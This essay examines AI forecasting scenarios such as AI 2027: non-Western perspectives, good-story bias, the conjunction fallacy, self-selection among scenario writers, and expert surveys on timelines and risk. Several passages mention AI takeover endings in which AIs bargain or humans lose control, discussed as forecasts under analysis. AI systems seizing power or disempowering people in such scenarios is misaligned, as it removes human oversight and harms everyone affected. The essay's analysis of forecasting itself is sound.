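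Graylin's distinction is the most useful one. Two countries can compete over chips, exports and weapons for decades without a finish line. American controls on chip exports are part of that rivalry, but some officials tightened them because they believed in a finish line, so the rivalry and the story of a finish line are no longer fully separate. Kokotajlo also offers a reason to doubt that slowing down would give China the lead. Rodriguez and Cox report his view that Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too.

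### Futures from elsewhere

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of CFG's five scenarios, which offer a different view, from Brussels. In one of them, Plateau, European governments announce projects worth billions, and one member state's leading company nearly catches up with the American and Chinese leaders. By late 2026, talk of an arms race has largely faded because analysts no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive military edge. Developers adapt small models to particular languages and communities. European officials ask whether so much computing fits their climate targets, and they hesitate to restrict open models that help public services protect sensitive data.

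A follow-up, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, identifies twenty policy options for Europe and warns against basing all plans on one of the five futures. Most governments face this problem because they have to prepare for a future they can't choose. Two-country stories rarely consider it because their main characters make the choices. The European scenarios still partly overlap with other scenario work. The Centre sought informal feedback from other projects, including *AI 2027*, while writing them, and American companies dominate in its Big AI scenario.

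Cave and Dihal's collection *Imagining AI* (2023) covers a much wider range of regions. In its chapter on Chinese philosophy, Bing Song argues that advanced AI has caused less panic in China than in the West because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought doesn't set humans so sharply apart from the rest of nature. A writer from that background may be less quick to assume that humans and machines must fight for dominance. Transformer reports that China's economic planners compare AI with the steam engine and electricity. They focus on the more practical question of what AI will do for factories and an ageing workforce in the next few years.

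Upamanyu Pablo Mukherjee writes about the Indian film director Satyajit Ray's stories of Professor Shonku, an inventor in a small town who builds a robot at home for a few hundred rupees. Although the robot story, written in the 1960s, is a comic adventure, it imagines an important machine that comes from a poor country and costs very little, a possibility that *AI 2027* leaves out.

In her chapter on Africa, Abeba Birhane compares the current spread of Western technology companies across the continent with colonialism, because foreign firms own the systems, collect the data and decide which problems matter. On this view, a country can lose control of its future to an AI company long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Edward King's chapter on Brazil describes artists who use Afrofuturism, which imagines futures around Black history and culture, to resist racism in algorithms. In both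 chapters, AI strengthens an existing inequality.

*AI 2041* (2021), by the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee and the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan, puts similar concerns into stories set in 2041. Two of them, set in Mumbai and Lagos, have plots that don't depend on who reaches superintelligence first. In the Mumbai story, a family buys insurance from a company whose AI adjusts the price according to how they behave. When the daughter falls for a boy from a lower caste, the price goes up. Nobody programmed the system to consider caste, but it has learned that such a relationship predicts trouble for her. In the Lagos story, a shadowy client recruits a young video maker to fake footage of a public figure.

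These works raise questions that *AI 2027* and *Plan A* mostly leave out. Who owns the AI that a country's hospitals and banks depend on, and what happens if the owner withdraws it? Which languages does it handle well? Does it weaken old hierarchies of caste and race, or make them harder to see and fight? *Plan A* discusses how to share the wealth, but the countries that would receive it have little part in designing the arrangement.

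A scenario about only the United States and China can be right about who makes the big decisions and still leave out about four fifths of the world's population. That is a serious gap for a planner who wants to know what AI will do to schools, wages and elections, however likely the American forecasts are. Scenarios about Lagos may add little for a planner who wants to know which governments could stop an intelligence explosion.

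The gap is easiest to see in forecasting. The works from India, Africa and Latin America are mostly fiction and criticism, and hardly any make dated predictions that someone could grade as Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*. But researchers have searched for AI futures mostly in English, so a detailed forecast in Chinese, Hindi or Portuguese could have thousands of readers and still be missing from every list they have made.

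## How the needs of a story change a forecast

Satyajit Ray wrote his Professor Shonku stories to entertain, which does no harm because nobody expects them to come true. *AI 2027*, however, has to work as both a story and a forecast. If the features that make a scenario readable also make it less likely, readable forecasts will be skewed even when their writers are honest and well informed.

### What a readable story leaves out

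A story that people will finish usually has few actors, a conflict, events that cause one another, rising stakes and an ending, while real change often has none of these.

Readers can follow perhaps half a dozen characters, but a new technology involves thousands of firms, regulators and customers, and much of what they do shows up only in averages. In *AI 2027*, one invented company leads its rivals by three to nine months. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they invented it to avoid singling out a real one, but one leader is also easier to follow than five companies that keep swapping places. They add in a note that they expected the company to release models more often than the story shows, and that they left out many small releases "for brevity". Readers therefore see a few big steps instead of the many smaller ones the writers expected, which makes the same forecast look more sudden.

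Conflict requires somebody to stand in somebody else's way. A forecast built around conflict therefore leaves out problems without an opponent, such as a hospital that can't use an AI tool because its records are in the wrong format. It also leaves out routine cooperation, such as engineers agreeing on a technical standard.

A story in which each event causes the next leaves no room for interruptions from outside the plot, such as a recession or a fire at a chip factory. Such interruptions mostly cause delays, so the MIRI essay has people losing control at the end of 2027 in the most likely single story, but around 2030 or 2031 in the median one. *AI 2027* does include some events that its plot doesn't need. Several passages of the slowdown ending follow the 2028 presidential election, which has no effect on the bargain between the American and Chinese AIs.

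A story in which the stakes keep rising leaves out plateaus, reversals and worries that fade. A forecaster can resist this by including them. In Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, excitement about AI peaks in 2023, fades in 2024 when the products disappoint, and returns in 2026. A chip shortage also ends and then starts again.

Finally, a story needs an ending that settles something. In *Plan A*, an intelligence explosion begins soon after governments hand some final powers to the AIs around 2040. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that this timing is "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of doing it safely, people should give them until 2100. He was speaking only for himself, but if he is right, a reader who takes 2040 as the recommended date could be off by sixty years because of a decision about pacing.

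### Bostrom's good-story bias

These choices affect what is on the page. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, was concerned with what happens to people who have read and watched a great many such stories. His argument has five steps:

1. Much of what people hear about the future comes from films, television and novels.
2. These mostly show futures that are fun to watch or read about.
3. Futures that people have often seen in stories feel more familiar, and so more realistic.
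4. People's intuitions therefore overrate futures that make good stories and underrate dull ones.
5. Anyone who accepts this should believe less in dramatic futures and more in dull ones.

The film counts give the second step some support. In Boyd's list, films in which somebody stops a dangerous AI outnumber those that end in full doom by about four to one. The third step is a claim about psychology, which researchers have tested with experiments on imagining events. Bostrom only supposed that fiction shapes people's intuitions, and he didn't estimate by how much. He also called the evidence on how people misjudge risk ambiguous. The argument applies to intuitions, so it affects a forecast based on chip production figures only where the forecaster has to fill gaps with intuition, though a forecast about superintelligence has many such gaps.

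Bostrom illustrates good-story bias with a dull future in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning, no successor and no hero who fights back. This is hardly enough plot for a short film, but he thought it might be much more probable than a future in which heroes drive off an army of robots. Correcting for the bias would therefore shift belief towards the disasters that are hardest to sell as stories, and would "possibly" raise the total probability of disaster, so the bias is not in itself a reason to relax about AI catastrophe.

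That depends on a person's starting beliefs. Suppose two people hold the invented beliefs below. Each halves the weight they give to both dramatic futures, then rescales all the weights to total 100%.

| Future | First person, before | After | Second person, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fight a dangerous AI and win | 36% | 22.5% | 32% | 20% |
| People fight it and go extinct | 4% | 2.5% | 8% | 5% |
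| Gradual, mixed change | 48% | 60% | 56% | 70% |
| Sudden extinction without warning | 12% | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| **Extinction in total** | **16%** | **17.5%** | **12%** | **10%** |

Both people end up thinking that gradual change and sudden extinction are more likely than they had thought before. The first becomes more pessimistic overall, but the second becomes less so, because the second had mostly feared extinction in its dramatic form.

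In the race ending of *AI 2027*, most people die quickly, but only after a theft, a whistleblower and a close vote. In a duller version, a company trains a model, the tests look fine, and two years later everyone is dead. Good-story bias is a much stronger reason to doubt the whistleblower and the vote than to doubt the deaths.

### Why added detail is convincing

Stories also persuade through detail. But every detail is one more thing that has to be true, so adding one can never make an account more probable: P(A and B) ≤ P(B). People who judge A and B together more probable than B alone commit the conjunction fallacy.

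Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option.

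Tversky and Kahneman tested whether students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who wasn't a feminist. They asked another group to rate a version in which Linda was a teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% still rated the feminist teller as more likely. People also made the error when the question didn't use the word "probable". In a game with a die that had four green faces and two red ones, students won $25 if the sequence they picked came up. Of those playing for real money, 65% picked green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without its first green, although the shorter one comes up whenever the longer one does. Training helped in the Linda problem, where 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error.

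The experiments closest to AI scenarios were about future events. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Some saw only an outcome, while others saw the same outcome together with a possible cause. The figures are geometric means, which a few high guesses affect less than they would an ordinary average.

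| Who estimated | Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | A Californian earthquake | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

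The forecasters who were asked about the invasion and the diplomatic break together gave a probability more than three times as high as their colleagues who were asked about the break alone. Many of the forecasters used scenarios in their work.

Causal links between events seem to account for much of a story's persuasiveness. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the question combined one man's heart attack with another man's age. A well-made plot links its events, so it can seem more probable than it is.

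But the Istanbul result has a more charitable reading. No forecaster saw both versions, and those who saw only the diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland. If so, their 0.14% was too low because they had overlooked one way a break could happen, and the scenario helped the other group by pointing it out. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also said they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the 85% is not an estimate of how often everyday judgements go wrong.

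Detail can distort spending as well as belief. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes a study of business students about to travel to Bangkok. On average, they would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip, although the last policy included the other two. Officials who had just read a vivid scenario might likewise spend more to stop one particular plot than to guard against every plot of that kind.

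### Ten steps, twenty steps and many routes

If the steps in a story are independent, meaning that the success of one makes no difference to the others, their probabilities can be multiplied. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a 35% chance of all happening, the same figure as for the ten possible disruptions to *AI 2027*, and twenty steps have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). *AI 2027* has far more than twenty events, and its writers would not give all of them 90%, so the story will almost certainly not come true exactly as written.

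That is a weak objection to the forecast, for two reasons.

The steps in a scenario are rarely independent. The chance of the whole scenario is the product of each step's chance given that the earlier steps have happened, which can be much higher than the step's chance considered alone. Suppose ten otherwise independent steps all become more likely if AI research speeds up sharply, which has an 80% chance. Each step has a 98% chance if it does and a 58% chance if it doesn't, so each has a 90% chance overall (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.9). The chance of all ten is 0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.58¹⁰, or about 65%. A critic who multiplied ten separate 90% chances would get about 35%, which is too low by nearly a factor of two.

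The other reason is that an outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If each of five independent chains of events has a 12% chance of producing the same disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. A reader who finds the biological weapons in *AI 2027* far-fetched has reason to doubt that ending, but an AI takeover could happen without such weapons.

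According to Yudkowsky, people tend to overestimate the chance that seven independent events of 90% probability will all happen, which is about 48%. They tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven independent events of 10% probability will happen, which is about 52%. He puts human extinction in the second group because it could come about in many ways, including some that nobody has thought of. He adds that a list of alternatives makes an awkward prophecy. A writer has to choose one route, and readers then judge how likely the outcome is by that route.

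Reassuring stories can have the same weakness. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the slowdown ending shows people muddling through by luck, rude awakenings, changes of course, intense work on alignment and good people winning power struggles. If all five were necessary and each had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all of them happening would be about 17%. Here too the steps may well be correlated, since a rude awakening would probably lead to more work on alignment. There may also be many other routes to safety, which forecasters should look for as carefully as they look for routes to disaster.

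### What the writers say about their methods

Kokotajlo was aware of the problem when he wrote *What 2026 looks like*. He pointed out that most writers start with an idea of the ending and arrange the story to reach it, while real events happen in order and aren't designed to entertain. So he wrote an account of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on to 2026. He kept asking what would really happen, and sometimes had to keep an event he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one.

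The *AI 2027* team worked in the same way and say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They repeatedly wrote a draft through to its ending, scrapped it and started again, until they had a version they found plausible. This is a good defence against the charge that they chose a catastrophe and worked backwards, but it doesn't fully deal with good-story bias, which affects what people find plausible. The discarded drafts would be useful evidence, because if the team mostly threw out the ones in which events petered out, the needs of the story probably influenced the forecast.

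The defence also applies only to the race ending. The team needed several attempts to write the more hopeful slowdown ending, and they say it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

Scott Alexander seems to have made the prose of *AI 2027* livelier without changing the events, though the team's joke that the "fun parts" are his might suggest that he added the drama. He says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he did some of the writing and publicity and can't take credit for the forecast. Lively prose can still make the same events more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman quote a character in *The Mikado* who admits to adding details to help "an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

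Alexander also says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and also "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Unlike updating a numerical forecast, changing a date early in a long story means reworking everything that follows, so detailed stories will tend to lag behind their writers' opinions. This lag made the 2025 story faster than the team's median forecasts, but it could make a story too slow when forecasters are moving their dates earlier, as they did in 2026.

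Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast has no climax because it stops at 2026. He later said he had lost his nerve, but when he posted it he said he wanted feedback before writing the rest. Alexander adds that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post and that he could then say less in public. The forecast predicted events well, but that doesn't show that leaving out the ending helped, because the next five years were also easier to predict than the arrival of AGI.

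The forecast's biggest mistake fits the worry that a story's needs can change a forecast, because its account of propaganda has villains and rising stakes. In that account, political campaigns are using AI to change people's opinions by 2024, and by 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked Kokotajlo why this hadn't happened. Kokotajlo thought he might have wrongly assumed that technology companies would keep favouring the political left in their moderation and that the right would respond by building its own internet. That would be a mistaken extrapolation, which a forecaster can make without telling a story. He also said he was very unsure how much AI propaganda there is.

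### The case for writing the story anyway

Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a complete story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and said he sees stories as an addition to ordinary forecasting, not a replacement for it.

He thinks they are useful partly because they expose gaps. A future that sounded absurd sometimes turns out to consist of reasonable steps, and one that sounded sensible sometimes has plot holes that the writer can't fix. A real contradiction shows that a scenario can't happen, but a story without holes can still be false, and the experiments on causal links suggest that readers will believe it more than they should because its events fit together.

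Writing a story can also raise questions that nobody has asked. When Kokotajlo got to 2026 in his first forecast, he had to decide how chatbots would describe themselves and what they would say they wanted. He says he thought of the question only because he had reached that point in the story.

Detail can also be worth the added risk of error. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of 6–9% inflation may be more valuable than one of 3–12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. The best forecast balances being informative against being likely to be true. Kokotajlo made a similar point in 2021, when he challenged future critics to produce a forecast of their own from that year that was as detailed as his and more accurate.

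Dated details let other people grade a forecast. When *AI 2027* was graded, progress had been about 65% as fast as it predicted. But the parts that can be graded so far are mostly benchmark results, revenues and dates, which a forecaster could have published in a table. The story's needs had the most influence on the committee's vote and the two endings, which come last. If events have taken a different path by then, nobody will be able to grade those parts.

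## Who writes AI scenarios and what they expect

Even a forecaster who ignored the needs of a story could add to a skewed collection, because the people who write long AI forecasts may not think like other informed people. The argument that authors select themselves has three premises:

1. A detailed scenario takes months of work.
2. People do that work mainly if they expect AI to matter a great deal.
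3. Most informed people expect less from AI than that.

If all three are true, published scenarios will lean towards large effects even if every author is sincere. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 informed people expect AI to transform the world within five years. If one in ten of those 100 writes a scenario, and one in a hundred of the other 900 does, the first group will write ten scenarios and the second nine, so a tenth of the people will have written more than half of the scenarios.

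### How much work a scenario takes

*Plan A* took most of a year, which fits the first premise. But Kokotajlo and colleagues describe his 2021 forecast as lower-effort, and it did surprisingly well.

Writing scenarios is also getting easier. Language models did most of the drafting for *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. If scenario writers can work the same way, someone with only a mild interest in a dull future could write it up in a few days, though finding readers for it would be as hard as before.

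### Who pays for the work

The second premise fits some groups of authors much better than others, and it fits independent safety researchers and forecasters best. They depend mostly on grants and donations, and a donor who expects AI to be an ordinary technology has little reason to pay for scenarios about it. Many of these researchers and forecasters also want governments to act, which gives them a reason to write about futures where action is needed.

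Civil servants write scenarios to help departments test their plans, and their salaries don't depend on what the scenarios contain. They may avoid stories about human extinction, since a government that publishes one has to answer questions about it. The think tank RAND paid for its review with operating income and philanthropic gifts, and says that donors have no influence over its findings. Donors can still affect which subjects a think tank has the money to study.

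Investors who have bet on rapid progress, or on a crash, gain when other people come to share their view. Novelists need readers. Some people belong to two groups, such as Kai-Fu Lee, the technology investor who co-wrote *AI 2041*.

Expecting AI to have large effects may lead people to write scenarios, but it doesn't determine how fast change happens in those scenarios or how they end. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect large effects and have written a long essay and a book describing slow change.

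### The team behind *AI 2027*

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI. Thomas Larsen did safety research at MIRI and founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean held a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, as did Brendan Halstead, who joined the team later. These careers suggest a fairly small network of people who were already worried about AI. But an editor commissioning a well-informed forecast would also look for people with these careers. Eli Lifland ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting competition, so the team selected for skill as well as concern.

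In a funding appeal, the AI Futures Project (2025) complained that many influential people were barely paying attention to AGI. It asked for $1.9–4.7 million to operate until the end of 2026. By September 2025 it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, and $3.05 million from private donors. This money came too late to influence *AI 2027*, but it helped determine who would write the next scenario.

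Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made a small donation and commented that the scenario was substantially faster than he predicted, though "scarily plausible". His case suggests that funding can favor scenarios that express concern about AI without favoring those that predict early dates.

The appeal also gives a rare view of how a team chooses which futures to write. The AI Futures Project gave a 50–75% chance of prioritizing an ending with recommendations for governments, which became *Plan A*. It gave only a 25–50% chance to writing other new endings. Among these, the team was especially keen on one with a later AGI date, to show that it wasn't confident about 2027. It ranked this slower version below the recommendations even though it knew that its published story moved faster than it expected AI to progress.

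The team's dates were not extreme for 2025. The MIRI essay compares them with forecasts on two public sites, Metaculus and Manifold, where the median date for AGI was then 2031. Lifland's forecast was only somewhat earlier. But people choose whether to forecast AI on those sites, so these forecasters may be self-selected in much the same way as scenario writers.

### When informed people expect AGI

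Surveys can reach people who would never write a scenario. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, then the largest survey of AI researchers. The 2,778 respondents had recently published papers at six leading venues. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date was 2116 for a question about every occupation instead of every task, even though the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event.

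A smaller change in wording also shifted the answers. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the "every task" milestone 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. A gap of ten or fifteen years between scenario writers and researchers could therefore come entirely from how the questions were asked.

In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of the "every task" milestone, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* was thus a minority expectation among researchers in 2023, though not a fringe one. They answered before the 2026 evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

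The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, as well as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' answers from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

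The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. For somebody who gave all the median answers, the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The overall chance by 2039 is 20% (0.8 × 0.25). By contrast, the *AI 2027* forecasters in November gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The panel answered before METR's autumn reports, and its question required a product on sale, a price limit and agreement among panellists. Those differences probably explain some of the gap, but not all of it.

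Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel in 2025, originally reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute revised this after titotal (in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*) and other readers pointed out that panellists had been predicting their colleagues' answers. A panellist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 23%, even if they saw no chance of a majority choosing it.

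The third premise of the self-selection argument looks false when applied to how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how AI would rank among technologies by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture, and 11% to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity. Scenario writers differ from this panel mainly in how soon they expect such effects.

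In the 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to reach the "every task" milestone 11 years earlier than the others did. The early dates in published scenarios therefore don't seem to be peculiar to Americans. Having more Asian authors might change who acts in the scenarios without making the dates any later.

### How much danger they expect

Estimates of danger are harder to compare because surveys ask about different disasters. The two older rows below are mainly of historical interest. The first shows answers from superforecasters and AI experts who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose results Grace and colleagues also report. The newest answers come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

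| Date | Disaster | Who answered | Median chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI drives humanity extinct by 2100 | Superforecasters; AI experts | 0.38%; 3% |
| October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI researchers | 5% |
| May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Expert panel, if AI progress is slow to 2030; if it is rapid | 2%; 10% |

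The tournament's two groups also disagreed about dangers in general. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a median 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 among the experts, and 1% among the superforecasters. The experts study catastrophes for a living, and their higher estimates across different risks could reflect knowledge, selection, or both.

The *AI 2027* team and the 2026 panel disagree about what fast AI progress would lead to, as well as how likely it is. The panel's median expert considers a catastrophe this century five times as likely if progress is rapid, but even then gives it only a 1% chance of happening by 2030. The MIRI essay describes the *AI 2027* team as predicting a strong chance that everyone would be effectively dead within six years.

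Self-selection can be far stronger than this even when it takes much less effort. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event almost the same extinction question as the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers in that survey. Better AI and slightly different wording may explain part of the difference, but the audience had only chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Selection could be even stronger among people who choose to spend a year on it.

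The researchers' survey has a selection problem of its own, since only 15% of those invited took part. Grace, who led the survey, explains in *FAQ* how the team tried to limit this problem. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. Those who had thought about these effects a lot gave 9%, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think about AI a lot because it already worries them.

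The survey asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run results of machines that can do everything. Among academics, the median shares were 10% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 15% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. (Medians needn't add up to 100%.) If scenarios should appear in proportion to these beliefs, most of them should end in outcomes that are neither extremely good nor extremely bad. They could still reach those outcomes suddenly, because the question was only about the final result.

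### Hopeful company leaders

Self-selection also produces optimists, because somebody who expected little from AI would be unlikely to found or run a company that spends billions building it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both wrote widely known hopeful essays, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). Altman had already written that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence and a "glorious future", as Kokotajlo and colleagues note in their introduction.

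Company leaders have reason to sound hopeful because they need investors to pay for data centres, researchers to join them and governments to let them continue. Warnings can also serve a company by making its product sound powerful or its rivals reckless, so a chief executive's gloomy essay isn't necessarily more sincere than a hopeful one.

These leaders differ from other informed people in their timelines rather than their optimism. In the 2026 panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. But by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that experts expected much less progress than company leaders did. On timing, the leaders are closer to the *AI 2027* team than to the panel. The two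 groups also overlap, since Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner both came from OpenAI. A reader who balances a frightening scenario with a chief executive's essay will find that they disagree about the outcome but both expect it soon.

### Whether it matters who wrote them

Either side could be right where scenario writers and other experts disagree. People who work on AI safety may expect more because they know more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the predictions of a group that resembled scenario writers. Half of them expected machines to match people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is some evidence for their views on the pace of progress, but a year of good benchmark forecasts is little evidence about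 extinction.

Superforecasters have also moved towards the experts. On the ten-point scale behind the electricity comparison, their average rose from 7.50 in mid-2025 to 7.89 in spring 2026, close to the experts' starting average of 7.86. The experts' average rose to 8.06 over the same period. This pattern would fit the experts having noticed something earlier, but both groups could also have been reacting to the same excited news coverage.

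*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree sharply, so knowledge can't fully explain why people expect different AI futures. A better test would be to pay randomly chosen AI researchers to spend three months writing scenarios, and compare their expectations before and after. If they became as worried as the people who volunteer for such work, knowledge would be a better explanation than self-selection.

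An author's motives don't settle whether a claim is true either, though they are a good reason to check a forecast's assumptions more carefully. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a main funder of the *AI 2027* team, also helped pay for the 2023 survey, in which the median researcher put the danger at 5%. Grace adds that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone.

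Scenario writers can fairly complain that a sceptic who never describes an alternative can't be proved wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. But a critic can find a faulty step in a scenario without writing another one. If people listen only to critics who write scenarios, the debate will again consist of people who think the subject is worth months of their time.

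Dated numerical forecasts make sceptics' views much easier to test. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

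## How dramatic scenarios spread

Writers produce AI scenarios, but which ones reach a large audience depends on readers, editors and recommendation software. Sharing can have a much larger effect than writing because it happens repeatedly. In a hypothetical example, a dramatic scenario and a gradual one each start with 1,000 readers. In each round of sharing, every ten new readers of the dramatic scenario bring in eleven more, while every ten new readers of the gradual one bring in nine.

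| Rounds of sharing | Total readers, dramatic | Total readers, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18,531 | 6,862 |
| 20 | 64,002 | 8,906 |
| 30 | 181,943 | 9,618 |

Readers of the dramatic scenario each recruit only 22% more people, yet after thirty rounds it has nineteen times as many readers, because its number of new readers grows every round while the other's shrinks. If every ten readers instead recruited six people for the dramatic scenario and five for the other, both would soon stop spreading, at about 2,500 and 2,000 readers. A modest preference for drama therefore matters most for texts that are already close to going viral.

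Sharing can also reverse an imbalance in what gets written. If writers produced seven gradual scenarios for every three dramatic ones, the dramatic ones would still have three quarters of the readers after twenty rounds. In practice, though, the supply of new readers eventually runs out, and one popular podcast can reach more people than many rounds of forwarding.

### What people click on and what they share

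The best experimental evidence comes from Upworthy, a website that pioneered click-bait. Between 2013 and 2015, its editors showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one extra negative word would lift the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

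An advantage of 2.3% is tiny in a single round, but it would compound to 26% if it recurred over ten rounds (1.023¹⁰). But each experiment compared headlines for the same story, so it measured the effect of wording and can't show whether people would rather read about an AI takeover or about AI in tax offices.

Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, but a one-standard-deviation increase in such words lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%. The same increase in sad words raised the odds by 0.7%. They suggest that fear may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private.

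Studies of sharing partly support the idea that dramatic scenarios spread more easily. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2012) examined nearly 7,000 New York Times articles. Articles that evoked anger, anxiety or awe were more likely to reach the newspaper's most-emailed list, while sad ones were less likely. A one-standard-deviation increase in anger raised the odds of making the list by 34%. But positive articles did better overall than negative ones, so a hopeful and astonishing AI future might spread as widely as a frightening one.

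In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), William Brady and colleagues studied more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They found that tweets got about 20% more retweets for each word that was both moral and emotional. In the Upworthy experiments, however, moral words reduced clicks. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a later study of headline experiments, describes research on emotion as conflicting, with some studies finding an advantage for positive language and others for negative.

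The forecasters who get the most attention may also be less accurate than others. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the better-known experts tended to be less accurate. Experts who explained everything through one big idea made confident predictions that suited the media but were often wrong. This correlation doesn't show that any particular forecast by a well-known expert is wrong.

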